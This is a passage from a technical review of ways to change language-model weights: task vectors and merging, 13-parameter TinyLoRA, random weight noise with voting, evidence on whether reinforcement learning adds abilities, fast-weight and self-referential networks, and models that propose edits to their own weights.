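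The models also need to come from the same base model. Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starts can therefore do the same job with their neurons in different orders, and a task vector from one would change the wrong neurons in the other. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their neurons in the same order.

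Ilharco and colleagues added vectors from eight image-classification tasks, and the combined model kept about 91% of the accuracy of eight models fine-tuned separately for each task. Subtracting a vector can also remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

Choosing one strength for a whole model is crude, so in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2025), Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to choose mixing settings for each layer. They merged a Japanese language model with two maths models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. The search kept the settings that did best on 1,069 translated maths problems, and they then tested the merged model on 250 others.

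| Model | Japanese maths problems solved |
|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| First maths model | 18.4% |
| Second maths model | 30.0% |
| Merged weights | 52.0% |
| Layers from different models run in a new order | 36.4% |
| Both methods together | 55.2% |

The merged model solved many more problems than any of its parents. An answer counted only if the number was right and the working was in Japanese, which lowered the maths models' scores. The merge combined mathematical skill from two parents with fluent Japanese from the third, so it needed no new mathematics. This combination is useful and would normally take more training. It might count as elicitation by the standard of repeated attempts, because the second maths model already met both conditions 30% of the time.

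More recent work transfers reasoning itself. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two public Qwen2.5 models that had started from the same weights and trained on the same dataset. One had learned by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Subtracting the first from the second,

v = θ(reinforcement learning) − θ(imitation),

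should cancel the knowledge that both gained from the data and leave what reinforcement learning added. Adding v to compatible instruction-following models raised scores by 4.9% on GSM8K and 4.3% on a programming test, and by 12.3% on BIG-Bench Hard for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Subtracting v instead lowered the GSM8K score by 11.8%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

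A task vector can also transfer fine-tuning to a new release of the same model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. This raised accuracy on GPQA by 10.7 percentage points with no further training, and the resulting model beat Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on that test.

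These gains are larger and broader than those repetition or removal usually gives, and the edit takes only a subtraction and an addition. But the vector comes from an earlier training run, so any account of the gain should include the compute used for that run. Reinforcement learning may mostly make existing abilities more reliable, as Yue and colleagues' results with repeated attempts suggest. If so, adding a reasoning vector transfers that reliability, and the receiving model must already have most of the underlying skill. Merging saves the most compute when many developers can reuse one training run.

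## Large gains from very small or random changes

A task vector changes billions of weights, but some useful changes take only a few numbers to describe. In 2026, one group of researchers raised a language model's maths scores by training 13 numbers. Another group added random noise to a model's weights and kept the versions that tested best. These results are the strongest support for large gains from small changes, but most evidence suggests that the original models could already solve many of the problems.

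### Training 13 numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter. Ordinary LoRA has a minimum of about three million for Llama 3 8B, because it trains at least two full-length vectors for each matrix.

TinyLoRA uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix W into simple terms and picks out the strongest two. U holds their output directions, V holds their input directions, and Σ holds their strengths, σ₁ and σ₂. The new matrix is

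W' = W + UΣRVᵀ, with R = c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + …

Each P is a fixed 2×2 matrix of random numbers, and training sets only the coefficients c. Several weight matrices can share the same coefficients, so 13 coefficients can adjust all 196 weight matrices that the method adapts in Qwen2.5-7B.

Suppose σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 6, and there is one coefficient, c = 0.01, with a P whose rows are (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3). The update raises the strength of the first term from 10 to 10.05 and that of the second from 6 to 6.018. It also adds two weak links between the terms, of −0.02 and 0.006. Nearly every weight in the matrix changes slightly, even though one number, c, describes the whole change. REVIVE protects the strongest directions because disturbing them damages many abilities. That sensitivity may be why small adjustments there can have broad effects.

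Morris and colleagues found the coefficients with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the model writes four answers to each problem, and a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Each answer then gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one answer in four is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. This is fine-tuning, not a direct weight edit, but it shows how small a useful change can be.

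### What the 13 numbers achieved

Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 coefficients (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120 coefficients. However, in a second experiment that trained on harder problems, they report a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same unmodified model, and 13 coefficients raised it only to 91.8%. The 12-point difference between the starting scores probably comes from the prompt or the marking. It is almost as large as the 15-point gain in the first experiment, so much of that gain could come from the model putting its answers in the expected form.

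The harder tests are better evidence. The table shows scores from the second experiment, except in the first and last columns, which come from an earlier paper.

| Test | Unmodified | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
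| Average of six tests | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers gave about 66% of the gain from training every weight, and 196 numbers gave 87%. Some of the tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 3.3% to 16.0% is about four more correct answers.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the performance of reinforcement learning. It reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain a lot of irrelevant information. The loss covers every token, so the model has to learn the writer's phrasing and layout along with the mathematics, and nothing in the data separates them. In reinforcement learning, four right-or-wrong rewards carry at most four bits per problem. Features unrelated to correctness appear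 equally often among rewarded and unrewarded answers, so their effects cancel out over many samples. This explanation is a hypothesis. The difference could also arise because the supervised training used solutions that the model had not written itself, which may require larger changes than reinforcing its own answers.

The results also depend on the model. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen2.5 models for the same performance. They barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Qwen's main training data may have included similar problems, which would make its ability easier to bring out. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones.

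Twenty-six bytes can store 26 letters of plain text, which isn't enough to explain how to solve word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training only had to change the style, for example by making the model write longer solutions. They did not report testing this directly by giving the unmodified model hundreds of attempts at the problems that only the trained version solved.

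### Adding noise and taking a vote

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, improved models without any gradient steps. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each:

θᵢ = θ + σᵢεᵢ.

Here θ is again the full list of weights, εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σᵢ sets the size of the noise. The program scores every copy on a small set of problems and keeps the best, usually 50. Each of these copies then answers a new question, and the most common answer is used. This counts as a weight edit because there is only one round of candidates.

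RandOpt mostly matched or beat GRPO and two other standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. The tests covered maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, with models of up to eight billion weights. The largest gain was on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to make a target number from a given set of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on it rose from 10.8% to 63.6%.

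The comparison favours RandOpt, however, because its 50 copies vote on each answer, while the models trained by GRPO answered once. Voting helps any model whose right answers agree more often than its wrong ones. When the other methods also voted over 50 answers, all of them reached about 79% on Countdown with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. RandOpt's best single copy did much worse than its 50 copies together. Gan and Isola avoided running 50 copies for every question by distilling them into one model, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 58.8% to 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the vote. But distillation is training, so this gain doesn't come from weight edits alone.

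Gan and Isola also checked where the gain came from. RandOpt brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7% on GSM8K. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from answers that the original model had got right but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. So fixing the format accounted for about 60% of the newly credited answers. It also accounted for much of GRPO's gain on the same test.

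### Why noise works only near a well-trained model

How well random search works depends on how common helpful changes are. If a fraction p of random changes help, the chance of finding at least one in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 5,000 tries, the chance is over 99% when one change in 1,000 helps but only 0.5% when one in a million does. Gan and Isola measured this fraction in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that it rose steadily with size. RandOpt did nothing for a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, helped a little at 0.5 billion and worked well from about 1.5 billion. On untrained networks, it scored close to zero at every size.

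The effect also appears in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, adding noise to its weights produced many different continuations, and some fitted a new straight line better than the original prediction did. In an untrained network, the same noise barely changed the output. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so noise could not improve it. This suggests that noise helps when training has given a network several ways to respond and the network doesn't reliably produce the right one.

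In language models, the changes that help with one task often hurt others. Gan and Isola infer from this that "task experts" surround the weights of a large pretrained model, and they call such a region a thicket. On this view, the original model is a compromise among many of these experts.

### Getting the same gain from a frozen model

In the main reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and found that adding noise to a single layer of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was enough for most of the improvement on Countdown. They then left every layer unchanged and added noise only to the logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token.

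Each version gets its own list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, and adds the same list to the logits at every step. One version might slightly favour "Let" and avoid "So". The program keeps the versions that test best and lets them vote, as in RandOpt. This is technically the same as editing the biases of the network's final layer, but it can't change any computation before the choice of a token.

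The table compares several methods on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The weight-noise method selects from 5,000 candidates and the logit-noise method from 1,000. The ordinary vote uses 50 random answers from the unmodified model, with no selection.

| Test | Unmodified | Weight noise and vote | Logit noise and vote | Ordinary vote | Weights of selected versions averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 68.4% |
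| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 66.1% |

With 1,000 candidates, weight noise scored 74.7% on MATH-500, well below logit noise. With 5,000 candidates each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three.

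The ordinary vote explains much of the gain in this fairly strong model. Selection matters more in weaker models because most random answers are wrong. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 37.4% with weight noise and at most 34.3% with an ordinary vote. Selection can also favor versions that overuse a common answer. On a chemistry test, weight noise improved the same small model largely because the selected versions gave the most common answer 76% of the time, and they still scored below a program that always gives that answer.

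The last column matters most for weight editing because it covers averaging the selected versions into a single edited model that answers once. This model barely improves. If the 50 sets of noise are independent, their average is only about 14% as large as each one, so the averaged model is almost the same as the original. Most of RandOpt's gain comes from combining many answers, which a single weight edit doesn't do.

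Dufour and colleagues tested language models of up to seven billion weights, and accept that useful structure may still exist near the original weights. In a later study, *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models and kept the best 20. On GSM8K, at least one selected change still helped on new problems in 12 of the models. On average, only about 20% of the selected changes held up, so many had scored well on the selection test by luck.

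Gröger and colleagues argue that adapting a model to a task mostly means pushing its internal vectors in the same direction for every input. They trained a single vector for each layer and added it at every position. This raised average accuracy across 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a LoRA that, in one of the models, trained over 200 times as many parameters. Because the added vector never changes, only the original weights can distinguish one question from another. Random noise helps when it pushes the model in roughly the right direction. In line with this, random search found working changes more often for behaviours that tolerated a less exact push, and found none for the three that required the most precision.

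Gröger and colleagues also taught models an arbitrary cipher and a made-up lookup table, which the models could only have learned from the new training data. A constant push could store such a table, but using it still depended on an ability the model already had.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, TinyLoRA's 13 numbers might have done so. The best-known evidence against reinforcement learning creating new abilities is the repeated-attempts result mentioned earlier, from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the models they started from solved more when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva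 maths test, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, however, the starting model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first.

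Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on GSM8K questions it rarely answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 hardest questions it had answered correctly, at least one solution was sound. They also found that distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems the model could solve, because it introduced new ways of reasoning.

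More recent work mostly supports the earlier findings for mathematics. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with their starting models. Most of the gains came from finishing more answers within the output limit or getting finished answers right more often. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang repeated the test or read the solutions.

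In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning by changing about 4% of the tokens a model wrote. They had a Qwen3-4B model that had not been trained for reasoning write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the reinforcement-trained version's choice wherever the two preferred different tokens. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the trained model must have learned when such a word helps. After 256 attempts, the original and trained models had solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%.

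The best evidence on the other side comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which trained a transformer from scratch on rules for shortening strings of letters, a task where researchers can check every step. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". During reinforcement learning, it began to go straight from "bae" to "a", a valid shortcut that was not in its original rules. Such shortcuts let it solve long problems within a limit of 256 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. Tests with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits gave a similar result.

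This is a new capability at a fixed output limit. But the starting model could already do each step, so it might have solved some of these problems the slow way with a higher limit.

*AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that writes formal specifications for programs. After 256 attempts, the version trained with reinforcement learning had solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the version it started from. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed one that the starting version solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that learned to write simulations of bouncing objects went from almost zero to 60–70% on unseen combinations of features they had practised, but stayed near zero on kinds of motion that required a new idea.

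Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the starting model can already do. In GRPO, if every answer to a problem is wrong, every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models could master every part of a task and still fail to learn the whole, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After a little supervised training on complete solutions, the models could occasionally succeed, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

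*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to maths problems. In each of three rounds, the model was shown a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, and then trained with reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points on average, with part of the new ability coming from the teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share by 0.5 points.

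The balance can also shift during a single run. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion weights, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing.

Reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of existing ones when the model sometimes succeeds by chance or a teacher helps it start. But TinyLoRA used a short run on standard maths problems, where most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Its gains therefore probably came from eliciting existing abilities.

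### The cost of finding a small change

A change that fits in 26 bytes can still take a lot of computation to find. One GSM8K run by Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, or 90,000 answers in total. They tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so choosing the best setting for one size of update would take about 1.9 million answers. Testing 5,000 noisy copies of a model on 200 problems takes one million answers, though computers can test all the copies at the same time.

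Short descriptions are easy to find only when good ones are common or when something guides the search. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have about 4 × 10⁶² possible settings, far too many to test one by one. Reinforcement learning guides the search with gradients, while *How Low Can You Go* (2026) searches for TinyLoRA's coefficients with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier settings to choose the next one to try. Adding random noise has no such guide, so it works only in a model where many changes help. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 also adds only about 400 bits of information from the test scores, which is another reason to think the model already had the ability.

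Finding a change takes much less work when someone has already done the search. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes LoRAs that were trained on only 100 problems to imitate models already trained by reinforcement learning, and that matched those models on two maths tests.

The main training run takes the most compute. Gröger and colleagues tested their constant push on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training. After nine billion tokens, the push already raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the model with the push did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had trained on 105 billion tokens.

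## Networks that rewrite their own weights while running

In the edits described so far, a person or an outside program chose the new weights. Some networks instead change part of their own weights while they process an input. Researchers call these fast weights, and call the weights that change only in training slow weights. The idea is decades old, and several large language models now use it as a form of memory. Fast weights help a network adapt within a single input, but the network must first learn how to change them, which it does through ordinary training.

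### The delta rule

*Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) traces fast weights to a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a pair of networks in which a slow network learns to program a fast one. In DeltaNet, a 2021 version of this design, the slow network turns each input into a key k, a value v and a learning rate β. The fast network's matrix W then changes by the delta rule,

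W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

As in ROME's formula, v − Wk is the error in the current output. The learning rate β sets how much of this error to correct. If β is 1 and the key k has length one, multiplying the updated matrix by k gives exactly v. The network reads from this memory by multiplying W by a query vector.

Suppose W is a single row of two weights, both starting at zero. The first input gives k = (0.6, 0.8), v = 5 and β = 1. The matrix returns 0 for this key, so the error is 5 and W becomes (3, 4). The next input gives k = (1, 0), v = 1 and β = 0.5. The matrix returns 3 for this key, so the error is −2. Because β is 0.5, the update corrects half the error and changes W to (2, 4), which returns 2 for the new key. The update also lowers the output for the earlier key from 5 to 4.4, the same kind of interference that fact edits cause.

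Older fast-weight networks added the value without subtracting the current output. In the example, this would move the output for (1, 0) from 3 to 3.5, farther from its target of 1. The delta rule moves the output toward the target because, as *FG²-GDN* (2026) explains, each update is a step of gradient descent on the error in recalling v from k, so the network in effect trains a small part of itself on every token it reads.

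### A matrix that produces its own updates

DeltaNet's slow weights never change after training, so it always computes keys and values the same way. A third network could modify the slow weights, but then that network's weights would be fixed. In 1992 and 1993, Schmidhuber proposed avoiding this with a single network that modifies all of its own weights. It had special outputs that could select any weight by its binary address and change it. This is slow because a network with a million weights needs a 20-bit address for each one.

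Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the addresses with the delta rule, which can change a whole matrix at once. Apart from a normalisation step, their layer computes

y, k, q, b = Wx, and then W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ, with β = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ).

Some rows of W produce the output y, and others produce the key k, the query q and the number b that sets the learning rate. Each update moves the matrix's response to k closer to the target value Wq, which is its response to q. The update applies to every row, so it also affects how W computes the next key, query and learning rate.

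The smallest such matrix has four weights. The table shows what happens when it receives the input 1 twice.

| Weight that produces | At the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output y | 3 | 3.75 | 4.93 |
| The key k | 1 | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| The query q | 2 | 2.5 | 3.29 |
| The number b | −1.1 | −1.375 | −1.81 |
| (Resulting learning rate β) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

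In the first update, the learning rate is 0.25 and the key and the gap between query and key (q − k) are both 1, so every weight grows by 0.25 × 1 × 1, or 25%. In the second, the learning rate is lower, but the key and the gap are both 1.25, so the weights grow by about 32%. The first update has therefore changed how the matrix updates itself. In a larger matrix, the weights would not all change by the same percentage.

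Self-reinforcing growth can get out of control, which is one reason for the normalisation step. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes a related design for image models that was unstable until its developers limited the size of the updates.

The starting weights largely determine whether the updates are useful. A matrix of zeros produces no correction and stays at zero, while a random matrix makes arbitrary changes. Irie and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to find starting weights, the layer's only trained parameters, that lead to useful updates across many input sequences.

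### Tests on images and games

Irie and colleagues first tested few-shot learning, in which a network sees a few labelled examples of each of five new classes and then classifies another image. Guessing would score 20%. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, the self-referential network scored 47.0% with one example per class and 61.4% with five. DeltaNet scored 47.0% and 62.7%. HyperTransformer, which was designed for few-shot learning, did better than both, with 53.8% and 67.1%.

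Self-reference helped more when the task changed partway through. The networks classified a stream of images that switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. On the photographs, the self-referential network scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%.

The researchers also trained networks by reinforcement learning on six video games at once, then tested them on new levels. The table gives normalised scores.

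| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM (an older network with memory) | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-referential design with updates switched off | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential network | 34.6 | 20.0 |

The self-referential network clearly beat the version that could not update itself. Its lead over DeltaNet is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so most of the benefit may come from having fast weights rather than from self-reference. The score on new levels fell to 16.1 when the researchers reset the updates at fixed intervals instead of letting them build up over a whole game. The weights returned to their trained starting values at the end of each game.

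### Removing the outer loop

Researchers call the updates within one input the inner loop and the training that sets the starting weights the outer loop. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without the outer loop. They first proved that an ordinary network with enough memory can imitate any self-referential network by storing that network's weights in its memory. So if training sets the starting values, self-reference doesn't let a network compute anything new. It matters only without an outer loop, because an ordinary network would then have some weights that nothing could set.

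The method starts with a random self-referential network and lets it change its own weights as it runs. A program stores each new version with its average reward and runs the better versions more often. On a task with two options, only one of which gave a reward, the method found a version that always chose correctly after about 40 rounds. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On Cartpole, where the network has to balance a pole on a moving cart, self-modification improved faster than hill climbing and kept the pole balanced for about 100 steps. The two methods differed only in the source of the changes, so the selected networks had probably become better at changing themselves.

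The outside program still measured rewards, stored versions and decided which ones to run. This works like evolution, with the network's own updates in place of random mutations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method counts as a simple outer optimiser. The tasks were tiny, and no one has shown that the approach works for tasks such as language.

### Fast weights in language models

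Fast weights are now common in large language models. In the Qwen3.5 models, three out of four layers replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a forget gate that shrinks old contents before each update. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), each fast-weight matrix is 128 by 128 regardless of the text's length, so the computation for each new token stays constant. With ordinary attention, that computation grows as the text gets longer.

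Test-time training layers extend the idea by using a small network instead of a single matrix as the memory. For each token or batch of tokens, the layer takes a gradient step that makes this network better at predicting values from keys. When the small network is linear, the result is DeltaNet. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) dropped the keys and values and updated ordinary feed-forward layers to predict the next token. Its model with three billion weights predicted text slightly better than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

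Titans, another design from 2025, also uses a multi-layer network as its memory. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) combined Titans with self-reference in a model called Hope. In Hope, the parts that compute keys, values and learning rates also update themselves as the model reads, and they generate their own target values. Hope also has a chain of feed-forward layers that update at different intervals, so the slower layers keep information for longer.

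The table compares 1.3-billion-weight models that Behrouz and colleagues trained on the same amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average of eight language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| DeltaNet | 18.62 | 51.4% |
| Test-time training layers | 18.42 | 55.6% |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.8% |
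| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0% |

Most of these tests use short questions, which give a network little chance to adapt, so the scores mainly reflect how well each design learns in ordinary training. Hope also learned to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of a given symbol, which the Transformer could not learn to do. On two tests of this, Hope scored 100% on both, while the Transformer scored 46.4% and zero. But an LSTM, which has no fast weights, also scored 100%.

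Fast weights are much worse than attention at recalling exact details. The keys from a long text overlap in a matrix with only 128 columns, so the stored items interfere. Tandon and colleagues hid a number in 128,000 tokens of text. The model with full attention found it 86% of the time, while their own model and one with Gated DeltaNet layers each found it 5% of the time. Both models also had ordinary attention over the latest 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so the fast weights seem to have added nothing to exact recall. This weakness helps explain why Qwen3.5 keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers.

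### Where the update rule comes from

In all of these language models, ordinary training sets the starting fast weights, the parts that compute the updates, or both. Tandon and colleagues measured how much this training matters in a small Transformer with its attention layers removed, which could process only one token at a time. When the model was trained normally, updating its weights as it processed text improved its predictions only slightly. They then trained the starting weights to minimize the loss after the updates, which requires differentiating through the updates. With the same kind of updates, this version predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

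Anything the fast weights learn also disappears when the text ends. In one test, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn two unfamiliar languages in a row from material in the prompt. A standard model lost most of what it had learned, while a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory kept nearly all of it, though only within that context. To make such knowledge permanent, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, added a separate training phase that moves it into slower weights by distillation and reinforcement learning.

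### Whether self-modification can keep going

Two experiments from November 2026 let general language models make lasting changes to their own weights without gradients. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3.5-0.8B with statistics and samples of its own weights and asked it to propose edits, such as multiplying a block of weights by a constant. A program tested each edit on maths problems with known answers and kept those that raised the score. The edited model then proposed the next edit.

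The best runs raised accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. However, the original model often got stuck repeating itself and failed to finish about 90% of its answers. Nearly all the newly correct answers were to questions it had left unfinished, so the edits mostly fixed this fault. One edit raised MATH-500 accuracy to 24.2% by changing only 16 numbers, which control how quickly the first layer's fast weights fade.

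The model did not become better at proposing edits. In a control experiment where the original model proposed them all, the results were about as good on average. Random edits did as well as the model's own on GSM8K, but not on MATH-500. When Ling and colleagues ran the process longer, typical runs made little further progress, and one run's MATH-500 score fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 more freedom, letting it write code to analyse its weights, examine its internal vectors and compare its answers with and without an edit. Its best edit shifted one setting in every Gated DeltaNet layer and raised accuracy on 490 new maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. As in the smaller model, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Accuracy never fell over eight sessions, but five produced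 no edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the later gains came from finding a better edit to the same model rather than from an improved model improving itself further.

No network in these studies has kept improving in general ability without outer training or outside selection. *Towards Self-Editing Models*, a researcher's blog post, describes self-updating without an external optimiser as an unsolved design problem. Part of the difficulty is that the delta rule and related rules measure only how well a network recalls or predicts the current text, not whether an update helps with other tasks. In the experiments that produced lasting improvements, rewards or answer keys provided that information. A stronger test would let a network keep its changes across many unrelated inputs, with no further outer training or selection, and check whether it kept improving on unseen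 tasks.

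## Models that generate their own weight updates

The self-edits in the previous section rescaled or shifted a few existing weights, but models can also produce larger updates. In one approach, a hypernetwork reads a task description or a document and outputs a LoRA for a language model in a single pass. In another, a language model writes the data and settings for its own fine-tuning. Both can adapt a model with little human work, but there is not much evidence yet that the improvements build on one another.

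### How a hypernetwork learns to write weights

Hypernetworks for language models usually output low-rank updates, because a full update would have billions of numbers. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that these hypernetworks generate two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. A rank-8 update to the 4,096-by-16,384 matrix described earlier needs 8 × (4,096 + 16,384), or about 164,000, numbers.

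The simplest way to train a hypernetwork is to fine-tune an ordinary LoRA for each of many tasks, then train the hypernetwork to reproduce each LoRA from a description of its task. The other way is to train it end to end. This involves adding the generated update to the language model, measuring the loss on the task's correct answers, and passing the gradient back through the language model to the hypernetwork, training only the hypernetwork's weights.

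Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) compared end-to-end training with training on existing updates in *Text-to-LoRA*. End-to-end training scored 4.5 points higher on average on new tasks, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. One likely reason is that different numbers can describe the same update. With a single weight, B = 2 and A = 3 give a change of 6, and so do B = −2 and A = −3. A hypernetwork trained on both pairs as examples for similar tasks gets the smallest squared error by outputting their average, which is zero for both A and B and leaves the weight unchanged.

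### From a task description to a LoRA

Text-to-LoRA uses a hypernetwork trained on 479 tasks to generate a LoRA from a written description of a new task, without any training data for that task. The largest hypernetwork has 55 million parameters. The Decoder reports that the generated LoRAs averaged 74.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for LoRAs fine-tuned on each task. However, one ordinary LoRA trained on all 479 tasks does nearly as well. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports that it averaged 66.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.7% for Text-to-LoRA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from broad fine-tuning rather than from tailoring the weights to each description.

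Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, used the copying method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on several datasets, saved many versions of each LoRA, and trained a generator to produce those weights from a batch of the dataset's questions. The generator can then produce weights for a new dataset in seconds, using only some of its questions and no answers.

The reported gains of up to 30% are mostly measured against LoRAs fine-tuned on other datasets, which can perform worse than the unmodified model.

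| Test | LoRAs from other datasets | Unmodified model | Generated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 39.5% | 38.3% | 51.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 42.9% | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 33.2% | 32.3% | 64.1% |
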